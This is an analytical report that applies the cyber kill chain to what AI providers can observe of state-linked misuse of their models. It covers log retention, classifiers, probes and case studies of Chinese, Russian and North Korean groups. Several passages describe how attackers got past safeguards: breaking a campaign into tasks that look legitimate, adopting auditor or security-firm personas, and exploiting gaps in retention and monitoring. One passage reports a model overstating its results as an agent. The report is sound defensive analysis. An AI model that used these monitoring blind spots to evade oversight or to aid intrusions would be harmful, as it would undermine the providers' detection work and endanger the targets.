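# The kill-chain model and state-linked misuse of AI models: what a provider can and cannot see

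## The kill chain, advanced persistent threats and AI providers

The kill chain is a model from computer security that divides an attack on a network into stages that the attacker must complete in order. A defender who knows the stages can look for traces of each one and stop the attack at any stage where they appear. Three analysts at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin published the model in 2011, and the company still promotes it under a trademark, as in its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*. Since 2024, companies that run large AI models have also published accounts of attackers' activity, because they keep finding government-linked hackers and propagandists among their users. They often describe this activity stage by stage, using terms from network defence.

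### Advanced persistent threats

The Lockheed Martin analysts were concerned with a particular kind of opponent, the advanced persistent threat (APT). The usual definition comes from the entry *advanced persistent threat* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An APT is an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several routes of attack, including deception, to gain footholds in an organisation's systems. It uses those footholds to extract information, undermine the organisation's work, or prepare to do so later. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts when defenders resist.

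That definition does not mention governments, although most people who use the term have one in mind. When NIST presented guidance on defending against state-sponsored hackers, it applied the term to the skilled teams that nations employ to attack other countries. The broader term "state-linked actor" covers any person or group that investigators assess to be working for a government or in its interest. Investigators make that assessment with varying degrees of confidence.

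Groups of this kind work in stages because what they want is inside somebody else's network. To copy files from a machine, an intruder must first control it. That requires running code on the machine, which requires knowing whose machine to target and getting the code there. Older threats such as viruses and worms went through similar steps, but they spread automatically and against anyone, and anti-virus software and regular patching removed much of the risk. By 2005, however, British and American authorities were warning of emails written for particular recipients, which carried hidden programs past firewalls and anti-virus tools over a long period.

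*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) argued that the standard response to intrusions failed against advanced persistent threats because it wrongly assumed that defenders' work began after a break-in and that the break-in came from a flaw they could fix. Even if defenders fix one flaw, a group with money and patience will come back and exploit another. The paper proposed that defenders study the group and its habits as closely as their own weak points.

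### The seven stages

The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military doctrine, where it means the steps for striking a target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues applied the idea from the side of the defender, who tries to cause such a failure, and defined seven stages of an intrusion. The examples below follow an imaginary group that wants a turbine manufacturer's designs.

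1. Reconnaissance is the research and selection of targets. The group reads a conference programme and notes which of the manufacturer's engineers gave talks on turbine blades.
2. Weaponization joins a program for remote access to an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and packs both into a deliverable file. The group prepares a document that looks like a registration form.
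3. Delivery brings the file to the target. The group emails the form to the engineers. Attachments, websites and USB drives were the three commonest routes that Lockheed Martin's response team saw between 2004 and 2010.
4. Exploitation is the moment the intruder's code runs. An engineer opens the form, and a flaw in the document reader sets off the hidden code. Sometimes the group needs no flaw at all and simply persuades the person to run the program.
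5. Installation puts a backdoor on the machine, so that the group keeps its access after the document is closed.
6. Command and control is the channel back to the group. The backdoor contacts a server on the internet, and an operator begins to give it instructions by hand.
7. Actions on objectives are whatever the group came for. It collects the blade designs and sends them out, or it uses the engineer's machine as a stepping stone to a better one.

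The kill-chain paper lists the means a defender has to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade or deceive an attacker at each stage. For example, website statistics may reveal reconnaissance, a patch denies exploitation, and a decoy system can deceive an intruder who has reached the last stage. Coverage is thinnest at the start. Weaponization happens on the attacker's machines, where the defender has no sensors, so the tools listed for it are network monitors that can only recognise the finished product as it comes in. Advice from MITRE (2012), a non-profit that does research for the US government, reflects the same limit. It recommends searching open sources for warning signs of reconnaissance and analysing captured files for clues to how the attacker made them.

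### One break in the chain

The best-known claim in the 2011 paper is that the attacker must get through every stage while "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". For a single attempt this is close to a truism, since an email that never arrives infects nobody. But a group that is blocked today can send another email tomorrow, so Hutchins and colleagues needed a second argument, about cost. Attackers have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their work economical, and a defender who kept records can recognise whatever they reuse. Even a new exploit gains the attacker nothing if the email comes from a familiar address or the backdoor connects to a familiar server. Hutchins and colleagues concluded, against the common view, that aggressors have no inherent advantage over defenders. They add that this holds only if defenders put new countermeasures in place faster than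 the attacker changes methods.

Defenders keep indicators, which "Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" defines as any information that objectively describes an intrusion. The paper distinguishes three kinds. An atomic indicator, such as an internet address or an email address, cannot be broken into smaller parts without losing its meaning. A computed indicator is derived from the data of an incident, such as a hash, a short string calculated from a file that identifies exact copies of it. A behavioural indicator combines the other two to describe how an intruder works. For example, an intruder may habitually start with a backdoor that contacts a certain server at a certain rate, then later replace it with another. Each time an indicator matches, analysts have a new incident to examine, which leads to more indicators. The paper cautions that analysts who do not check where an indicator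 came from may apply it to the wrong group or to people doing nothing wrong, and the same risk exists in any system of this kind.

Because the stages happen in order, defenders can also infer earlier stages from later ones. If a defender finds a backdoor, which belongs to the fifth stage, the first four have already succeeded and left evidence to look for. *Security intelligence defining APT campaigns*, a SANS article from the Lockheed Martin team, describes the analysis as running backwards while the intrusion runs forwards, and warns that less mature teams often get stuck at the middle stages. A team that cannot work out how a malicious file arrived cannot block the next one on arrival. Failed attempts are also worth analysing. When a filter blocks an email because of a known address, analysts should still open the attachment safely to find out what it would have done, since the next copy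 may come by a route the filter does not cover.

### Three emails in March 2009

Hutchins and colleagues tested the argument on a case from their own company, Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009 its response team detected a suspicious attachment in an email about an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference. The sender posed as a real employee of the institute. Only five people received the message, and each had received similar malicious email before. The attachment exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March, so even a fully updated machine would still have been vulnerable.

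The analysts took the file apart and found a backdoor installer and a harmless document, both encrypted with a simple method. The harmless document would have opened on screen so that the reader noticed nothing odd. It was an exact copy of a form on the institute's public website, and from this the team learned something about the reconnaissance stage, which it had never observed.

The second email came a day later from the same email address and was about a missile defence conference. The recipients and attachment were new, and the sender had connected to the webmail service from a new internet address. The exploit, encryption key and installer were the same as before. The team blocked the email because of the repeated details and recorded the new ones.

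A third email arrived on 23 March. It looked unrelated because it had a different sender, different recipients, an empty body and a subject line about celebrities without makeup. The attached PowerPoint file exploited a zero-day, a flaw that neither Microsoft nor any defender knew about. Patching could not have helped, because Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and issued a patch on 12 May, fifty days after the email. But the sender had connected from the internet address that the team had recorded on 4 March, and the file carried the same backdoor as before.

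| Stage | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients; form copied from the institute's site | New recipients; another document from the same site | New recipients; celebrity slides |
| Weaponization | Simple encryption, first key | Same encryption, same key | Same encryption, second key |
| Delivery | First sender, first internet address | First sender, second internet address | Second sender, second internet address |
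| Exploitation | Known Acrobat flaw, no patch yet | Same flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Installation | Installer and backdoor | Same | Same |
| Command and control | One server | Same server | Same server |
| Actions on objectives | None | None | None |

The case shows the mechanism well. The internet address that revealed the sender of the third email was missing from the first, and the team had it only because it kept studying an attack it had already stopped. But three attempts at one company, chosen by the company's own staff to illustrate their model, are very little evidence of how often the method works. An attempt that shared nothing with the earlier ones would not be in the table, because nobody would have connected it with them. The staff describe the overlap on 23 March as minimal. The team could make the links only because it held the whole email, the whole attachment and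 its own network records, and could examine them for as long as it liked.

### MITRE ATT&CK

Public reports on intrusions now often use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, alongside the kill chain. Tactics are the aims an attacker may have at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords. Techniques are ways of reaching those aims, such as copying the passwords that a computer holds in memory. The entries come mainly from published reports of real intrusions. MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 to document how APTs behaved inside Windows networks, and it has since grown to cover cloud services, mobile devices and industrial systems.

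MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ATT&CK tactics have no order and that a single intrusion may not include all of them, whereas the kill chain has ordered phases at a higher level of description. An analyst who places an event at the fifth stage of the kill chain is therefore also asserting that four other stages came before it. An ATT&CK label implies no earlier stages, which makes it safer to apply to a fragment of activity but less informative about the rest. Critics of the kill chain have long objected to its fixed order.

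The catalogue also changes. MITRE's April 2026 *Updates* split the defence evasion tactic in two. The October 2026 *Updates* added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and brought the part for company networks to 15 tactics and 227 techniques. Counts made under different versions may therefore not match.

### Providers and the first disclosures

A provider is the company that runs an AI model and serves it to users. People mainly reach the model through a chat product, a programming interface that connects it to their own software, or a coding agent, which is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by running tools and reading the results. State-linked actors use the same routes. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity, and found that 80% had misused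 its coding agent, Claude Code. A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download and run is not a provider to those users and sees none of what they do.

Public reporting on state-linked use began on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed five groups that had been using OpenAI's services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describe mostly modest requests. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. The North Korean group Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defence issues and drafted text of the kind it used in deceptive emails. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, also used the model to write emails, including one meant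 to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon, wanted help with code, translation and background research. The model declined when Salmon Typhoon asked for code that appeared to have a malicious purpose.

OpenAI closed the accounts and concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks. Microsoft found no significant attack that used the models it was monitoring. Both companies wrote that the email drafts were "likely" for phishing, which means they were guessing at a later stage of the kill chain from a request made at an earlier one.

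Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to nation states, and knew the infrastructure many of them operated from. It observed the groups' activity on that infrastructure and passed the information to OpenAI, which looked for matching use of its platform. The first public case of a provider exposing state-linked users thus began with indicators like those from 2009, gathered by a company that also defends networks. Neither account suggests that the requests alone would have exposed these users, and a request to translate a technical paper is very unlikely to have done so.

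Within months, reporting widened to propaganda with OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The reported uses also grew more serious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed an operation run through its model to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, the company was describing attackers who left large parts of an operation to AI while they supervised, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

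It is harder to say how common this has become. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, found that most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media, with people deciding on targets and deployment, and that experiments with agents had not reached any scale. The gap may partly reflect selection, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable, not as typical misuse. It may also partly reflect timing, since Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported later, in November, that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems.

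These companies borrowed the kill chain from Lockheed Martin analysts who were defending their own network. The analysts knew who the target was, they had the malicious email and file, and an attacker who wanted their data had to come to them. An AI provider usually has only an account and a series of requests, and the target is a stranger who may never learn that the provider exists. Some companies are in both positions. In the May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, for example, Google combines what it sees on its Gemini models with investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Most of the time, though, the attacker can carry out any given stage elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which looks back on two years of such cases, notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model. The kill chain gave network defenders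 an advantage because intruders could not avoid them. It is an open question how much of that advantage remains for a company that sees intruders only at the stages where they choose to use its model.

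## What it takes for a provider to observe a stage

An AI provider that finds a request for backdoor code knows much less than a network defender who finds a backdoor on a company laptop. The defender knows that somebody put the backdoor there. The provider's user may be a student or a security tester, and even a real attacker may never run the code. Comparing what providers and defenders see therefore requires a stricter definition of observing a stage.

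### Five conditions

In the rest of this report, a provider "observes" a stage of a campaign when five conditions hold. This breakdown is original to this report.

1. Contact: the attacker uses the provider's model for some part of the stage.
2. Record: a copy of the exchange survives, and the provider's staff or automated systems may inspect it.
3. Recognition: the provider can tell the exchange from legitimate use.
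4. Linkage: the provider joins the exchange to the same actor's other activity.
5. Confirmation: there is evidence that the stage took place in the world, beyond the word of the user or the model.

Write C for contact, R for record, G for recognition, L for linkage and F for confirmation. The chance of observing a stage is then a product of conditional chances, in which the upright bar means "given":

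P(observed) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(G | C, R) × P(L | C, R, G) × P(F | C, R, G, L)

Suppose the imaginary group that wants a turbine manufacturer's designs is researching the engineers. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 60% chance that the group uses a certain provider's model for this research, and a 90% chance that a record survives if it does. The provider recognises 30% of recorded exchanges, links half of those it recognises, and confirms 40% of those it links. The chance that all five happen is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0324, or about 3%, although no single factor is below 30%. Perfect recognition would raise it only to 10.8% if the other factors stayed the same.

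They probably would not stay the same, because the conditions affect one another. A request that looks harmless alone may look very different beside twenty others from the same account, so linkage often has to come before recognition. The formula allows the conditions to go in any order, as long as the numbers are changed to match. In the example, the provider both recognises and links 15% of recorded exchanges. It would reach the same 15% by first linking 20% of them to other activity and then recognising three quarters of those.

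A provider can, and often should, ban an account on recognition alone, even though recognition falls well short of observation. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score for banned accounts with this in mind. The score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. They decided against multiplying because one missing component would have made the score zero, and they wanted a user who had built working malware to stand out even without any sign that the user had deployed it. Their sum ranks accounts by how much they should worry a defender. The product above measures only whether the provider knows that something happened, so the same malware developer would score zero on it.

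### Contact

A provider has contact with a stage only if the attacker uses its model there, and the attacker can do without the model at any stage. When the attacker does use it, the amount of information that reaches the provider varies greatly with how the attacker accesses the model.

In a chat product, the provider receives what the user types or uploads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, for example, a small set of accounts that probably originated in China. One account uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email that would flatter the person into a paid consultation. OpenAI had the request and the draft but could not determine whether anyone sent the email.

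An API customer may be a single attacker with a script, or a company whose product serves thousands of people. In the second case, the provider knows the company but may know nothing about the person typing. OpenAI's developer documentation makes customers with reduced logging responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

A provider can observe the most when the user works through a coding agent. In each tool call, the model requests a command, the user's machine runs it, and the output goes back to the model so that it can choose the next step. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the tools for running commands and editing files operate in the user's environment, so Anthropic does not execute the commands itself. But the commands and their results still pass through its model. When an intruder uses an agent during a live operation, the provider therefore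 receives the commands and results as the work happens, including replies from the victim's systems. It does not see activity whose output never returns to the model. If the agent starts a program that copies files for a week and reports to another server, the provider sees only the launch.

### Record

Whether a provider keeps a record of an exchange depends mostly on its contract with the customer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. With OpenAI's approval, customers can have their content excluded from the logs under Zero Data Retention or a similar arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring.

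Anthropic's data retention rules depend on the model. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only by looking across many requests. The documentation is less clear for other models, because it gives 30 days as the standard workspace setting but also includes a commitment to keep no conversation content by default.

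When a customer buys a model through a cloud reseller, the service they choose determines which company holds their records. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages on its own cloud, the cloud company processes the data and any retained content stays in its environment. Amazon also offers the Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of early December 2026.

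| Route | Who holds prompts and answers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or Claude Code on a consumer plan | Anthropic | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a conversation |
| Anthropic's interface, standard retention | Anthropic | 30 days |
| Anthropic's interface, older zero-retention contract | Nobody, once the answer has gone out | Not available for Covered Models without special authorisation |
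| Amazon Bedrock, or Claude managed by Google | The cloud company | 30 days for Covered Models; otherwise the cloud company's terms |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage | The customer | A rolling period for automated review |

Flagged content is an exception to most of this. If an automated safety system flags a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under a zero-retention contract. For commercial products, it keeps the classification scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. According to its help pages on zero retention, it also keeps classifier results for customers whose prompts it does not store.

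The exception matters because advanced persistent threats work over months. If a group researches its targets in March and breaks into their networks in June, the provider will have deleted the March requests unless something flagged them at the time. The Lockheed Martin analysts could go back to an old email when they found a new one related to it. A provider can do this only for exchanges that looked suspicious at the time or took place in the last few weeks. The record therefore depends partly on recognition, because an exchange that the provider doesn't recognize as suspicious at first may be gone by the time there is a reason to look again.

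During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to reconcile monitoring with customers' demands for secrecy. They began from opposite positions, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but not the content.

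Anthropic announced a similar approach in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* rejects checking each interaction and immediately discarding it, because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts. Customers can store the data themselves while Anthropic's automated systems analyse it, and any flags go to the customer's own security team.

These designs keep part of the record usable, because software can search it for patterns. Investigators at the provider still cannot read it unless the customer agrees to share it, which probably makes it harder to connect activity across customers. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models from a particular customer when it needs to investigate severe risks, an option it calls Safety Retention. Its staff may then review content that classifiers have flagged. But OpenAI must first notify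 the customer in writing, which would warn a customer who was the attacker.

Both companies decide which applicants to approve, so a state-linked group is unlikely to obtain one of these contracts under its own name. An intruder is more likely to use a key stolen from a customer that has a contract, and in that case it makes sense to send the alert to the customer.

### Recognition

Providers use automated classifiers to sort through more exchanges than their staff could read. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to belong to a category such as ransomware development. It can examine the request, the answer or both. When the score passes a threshold, the provider's system may block the exchange, flag it for review, or let it through and add the score to the account's history.

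A probe does the same job using a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. These numbers encode information the model has extracted from the words. Developers record them for harmful and harmless examples and train a simple classifier to separate the two. A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. It may catch a harmful request in unusual wording if the model has correctly interpreted the request's purpose. But if a cover story leads the model to interpret the request as part of a legitimate test, the activations may contain little sign of harm for the probe to detect.

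Anthropic uses both methods. After studying the 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues reported that the company had expanded its classifiers and probes to cover techniques common among the riskiest actors. On its most capable models, Anthropic blocks ransomware development and mass data theft request by request. It sends riskier dual-use work through a verification programme for defenders, because the text of such a request is the same whoever writes it. Even a better classifier could not tell an attacker from a defender by that text alone, so the provider needs other evidence, such as the account's history or proof of the user's job.

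Attackers can exploit this by splitting a campaign into small tasks. In the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' software divided the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators posed as employees of security firms. Anthropic eventually detected them because the attack was sustained. A provider that lowers its detection threshold to catch such tasks earlier will flag more innocent users, who vastly outnumber attackers.

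Recognising misuse sometimes takes no skill because users say what they are doing. Some of the users OpenAI banned for running romance scams from Cambodia had asked the model for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". People also tend to reveal what their organisation does when they use a chatbot for office work. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about one Chinese influence programme from a user who wanted help wording internal reports.

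### Linkage

OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behaviour by threat actors rather than on isolated interactions. Finding these patterns requires linking exchanges over time, and often across accounts. For the consultation emails, OpenAI's investigators had the language of the prompts, hours of activity that matched the working day in mainland China, and the name of a fictitious consulting firm in the drafts. Each of these clues is weak on its own. The firm's name was much more useful than the other two, which millions of people share, because so few people had any reason to use it.

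Privacy-preserving analysis can help a provider spot misuse across its whole platform. One such tool is Clio, described in a help article in Anthropic's *Commercial Customers*. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts read descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. This can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to train a classifier for, such as many accounts making almost the same request. It is less suited to finding a state-linked actor with a handful of careful accounts, because Clio hides small groups of conversations to protect the people in them.

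Human investigators usually start work after a flag or a tip. A tip from Meta, for example, led OpenAI to investigate a Russian-origin account that wrote articles about African politics. For Covered Models, Anthropic's staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The investigators then look for related accounts, search the open web and compare notes with other companies. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them and using Claude to go through the data.

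A provider can clearly link two accounts to the same actor without knowing which group or government is behind them. Attribution is a further judgement that often depends on what others have published. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic wrote that its attribution of one espionage actor was consistent with public reporting that tied the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group.

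### Confirmation

Evidence that a stage took place can come from the public internet, a victim, another company or the output of an agent's tools. Published text is the easiest to check. When a user linked to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven posts for X from a single prompt, OpenAI found six of them there, each under a different account. File theft leaves no such public trace, and the provider may depend on a victim who has not noticed the theft or does not want to talk. In the Midnight Blizzard case, Anthropic could cite a Microsoft report of July 2026 on the same method of attacking hotel guests through their WiFi.

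Observing a stage is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its reports of success may be wrong. Claude often overstated its findings during the 2025 campaign. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Both the attackers and Anthropic had to check its results. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets but validated only a handful of successful intrusions. The raw output of a command is better evidence than the model's summary of it, though the output may still come from a practice network that the user built.

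### Three hard cases

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians in the name of foreign residents. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was evidently the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model, and found one of the report's hashtags spreading on a small scale on X, Pixiv and Blogspot.

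The refused request meets the conditions for observing the planning stage. It came through the model, OpenAI had a record of it and recognised it, and the later report supplied linkage and, with the hashtag, fairly good confirmation. The posting fails the contact condition, because the attacker did it elsewhere and the posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI inferred the posting from the later report, much as the Lockheed Martin team inferred reconnaissance in 2009 from a copied form. If the user had left after the refusal, OpenAI would have known only about the plan. A refusal denies the attacker one tool, but the attacker can still carry out the stage without it.

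The second case is criminal, but state-linked groups make requests of the same kind. Scammers posed as American law firms that recovered money for fraud victims, and they most commonly asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets. A request to translate a lawyer's assurance about fees looks harmless, so recognition fails for any classifier that judges the message alone. But some accounts in the same network also produced fake bar association cards and attorney registration records. Once OpenAI had linked the accounts, it could treat every translation as a record of contact with a victim. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings about the scheme, which helps with confirmation.

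An influence operation in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) left similar traces, with requests to extract usernames, remove links and format data for worksheets. Such requests count as observed once the provider links them to the rest of the operation, however each one looks on its own. A provider that checks each exchange once and then discards it loses the records it needs to make that link.

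The third case is a boast. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as their claim. Under the definition above, their control of the chargers counts as unobserved, even if the record of the conversation is clear. The claim may be true, but extortionists gain from sounding dangerous.

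Many boasts can be only partly confirmed. The Chinese user's reports claimed that colleagues had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, until the platform restricted his account. OpenAI found that the account was restricted and that searches for his name returned several lookalike accounts, but it could not confirm that anybody had sent the complaints. The explanation for the restriction comes from the user alone, so on a strict reading OpenAI confirmed an outcome but not the stage that supposedly produced it. The drawback of this strict reading is that a true boast also counts as unobserved when the activity leaves no public trace, as with quiet theft from a network.

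## Reconnaissance and tool-building

A victim can see little of the first two stages of an intrusion because they take place largely outside its network. An AI provider can often see more, because this work consists mostly of reading, writing and programming, which people use language models for. In May 2026 Google reported that attackers most often use models as ordinary users do, for research and solving technical problems.

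That resemblance also makes recognition the weak condition at these stages. Nobody has attacked anything yet, so the provider has no damage to examine.

This section uses the wider name "tool-building" for the second stage because weaponization, in the 2011 model, meant only packing a malicious file. Providers' disclosures cover much more preparation, including searching for new flaws, writing malware and building server networks to hide behind. MITRE ATT&CK has a tactic for such work, resource development, but the kill chain has no separate stage for it.

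### Choosing a target

Google saw users ask for detailed organisation charts of large companies' departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. They also asked about the companies' relationships with outside firms. According to Google, an attacker can use the answers to write convincing emails to people with administrative privileges or access to sensitive data. That is plausible, but a recruiter or a sales team would want the same charts.

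One request was much easier to recognise. The user asked for the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer and for photographs of the person using it, which few legitimate jobs require. Google noted that this kind of interest often comes before an exploit made for the device. That is an inference about a later stage, and Google did not report finding such an exploit.

The provider may also see only part of the research. CyberScoop, reporting on Google's findings from late 2025, wrote that state-sponsored groups nearly always used Gemini as one tool among many. A North Korean group used it to pull together information from open sources. Google can see such a summary but not what the group does with it in other software. Google learns more when an actor returns repeatedly. It saw a suspected Chinese actor use Gemini for initial research on targets and then for several other parts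 of the same campaign, including research into phishing.

Victims can see more of the reconnaissance when agents do it, because agents probe the victims' systems directly. Google described a suspected Chinese actor who used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike worked with a memory system that stored findings about the target's exposed systems, and it switched between scanning programs without waiting for instructions. Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google does not name the model behind these tools, so it is unclear whether Google saw the activity as the model's provider or as an investigator.

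### Looking for flaws

Chinese and North Korean groups have shown particular interest in using models to find vulnerabilities. Google reports that a group it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in compiled software, and invented a story about auditing a device. The group was researching the software inside TP-Link devices and programs that use the Odette File Transfer Protocol, a standard for exchanging files between companies.

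Google treats the persona as a simple form of jailbreaking, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. The persona is weak evidence about the user, because real auditors also tell a model that they are auditors, sensibly, to get a better answer. Google already tracked UNC2814 as a threat group, which probably helped identify the user more than the wording did.

APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts that worked through publicly listed vulnerabilities and tested proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that show a flaw is usable. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time has only a question about a flaw that anyone can look up. A provider can see the repetition only by looking at the whole series, and even then, a company deciding which of its clients' systems to patch first might send a similar series. Google observed the prompts and inferred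 from them that the work gave APT45 a stronger arsenal than it could practically manage without AI.

Some groups also tried to make the model better at this task. They experimented with a public add-on for Claude Code that contains a condensed record of more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities, which the Chinese bug-reporting platform WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. Given such examples, a model is more likely to notice flaws in a program's logic. Other actors ran agents against deliberately vulnerable systems of the kind that computer security students practise on. This suggested to Google that the actors wanted to make their exploits reliable before using them.

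### One setting in a program

The clearest case of recognition from content alone concerns APT27, a Chinese-linked group that used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Companies use such programs to manage delivery vans and office phones. Google took one setting as a sign that the group was building an anonymisation network, a chain of relays that hides where an attack comes from. The setting limited connections to three hops, meaning that traffic would pass through three intermediate machines, while an ordinary virtual private network usually has one.

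The program also listed mobile WiFi units and routers among its supported devices. Google inferred from this that the network used SIM cards to obtain IP addresses that look residential. Both inferences are reasonable, and Google hedges them with "likely" and "suggests". A developer of privacy software could also choose three hops, but the setting was more suspicious here because Google had connected the account to APT27.

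Google's ATT&CK table lists the case under command and control, the stage in which the group would eventually use the relays. The provider therefore had notice of that stage long before the victim's defenders, who would see only traffic that appeared to come from a home internet connection.

In other cases the evidence came from the finished tool. Two malware families used in Russian-linked intrusions against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contain large amounts of code that does nothing useful. LONGSTREAM has 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time, and comments in CANFAIL's code mark the blocks that the program never uses. Google concluded that the attackers had probably asked a model for filler to disguise the harmful parts. The Lockheed Martin team had also drawn evidence from finished tools in 2009.

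Google used the same method on an exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular server administration tool, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The script was full of tutorial-style explanations and gave the flaw an official-looking severity score that a model had made up. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe it was Gemini. It informed the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack. Google caught the exploit because it also investigates attacks; as a provider, it had no contact with the tool-building.

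### The students in Changsha

Anthropic saw far more of a group it calls GTG-10007, whose members used Claude to run most of their work. They were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in computing and communication engineering. One of the two had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another, QiAnXin.

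The group targeted about fifty organisations in sectors including education, retail, energy and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, entered a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group's vulnerability research ran around the clock, including while its members were away. The main target was a major security product that companies install to detect intruders. In parallel, agents studied the software inside network appliances, proposed possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. They tested each exploit on a laboratory copy and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Other agents mapped foreign government networks, and each round of results added targets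 for the next. Another thirteen agents collected public military and government material on a schedule.

So much of this passed through Claude that contact and record were strong. Recognition is harder to judge. A commercial research laboratory could also study a product, write an exploit and test it on a copy in almost the same cycle, then report the flaw to the manufacturer. But in another workstream, this group tried to exploit the same appliances on several governments' networks. Once Anthropic linked the two workstreams, the research looked like preparation for attacks.

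Anthropic says the group validated its discoveries in its own laboratory, which is good evidence that the exploits worked there, but the dozen or more findings on appliances remain only "possible". Anthropic calls the operation espionage and notes that some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it names no government agency behind the operation. It also says the members confined their hands-on work to victims inside China. That is strange behaviour for spies working for Beijing, and it fits badly with the stolen Southeast Asian records unless the agents retrieved those by themselves. Students building a reputation, or contractors with several customers, would explain the facts about as well as state spies would.

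Investigators used to infer a state's money and staff from years of exploit research against several products at once. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of who is behind an operation. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from Google's September findings. Serious tool-building is therefore weaker evidence than before that a user is state-linked.

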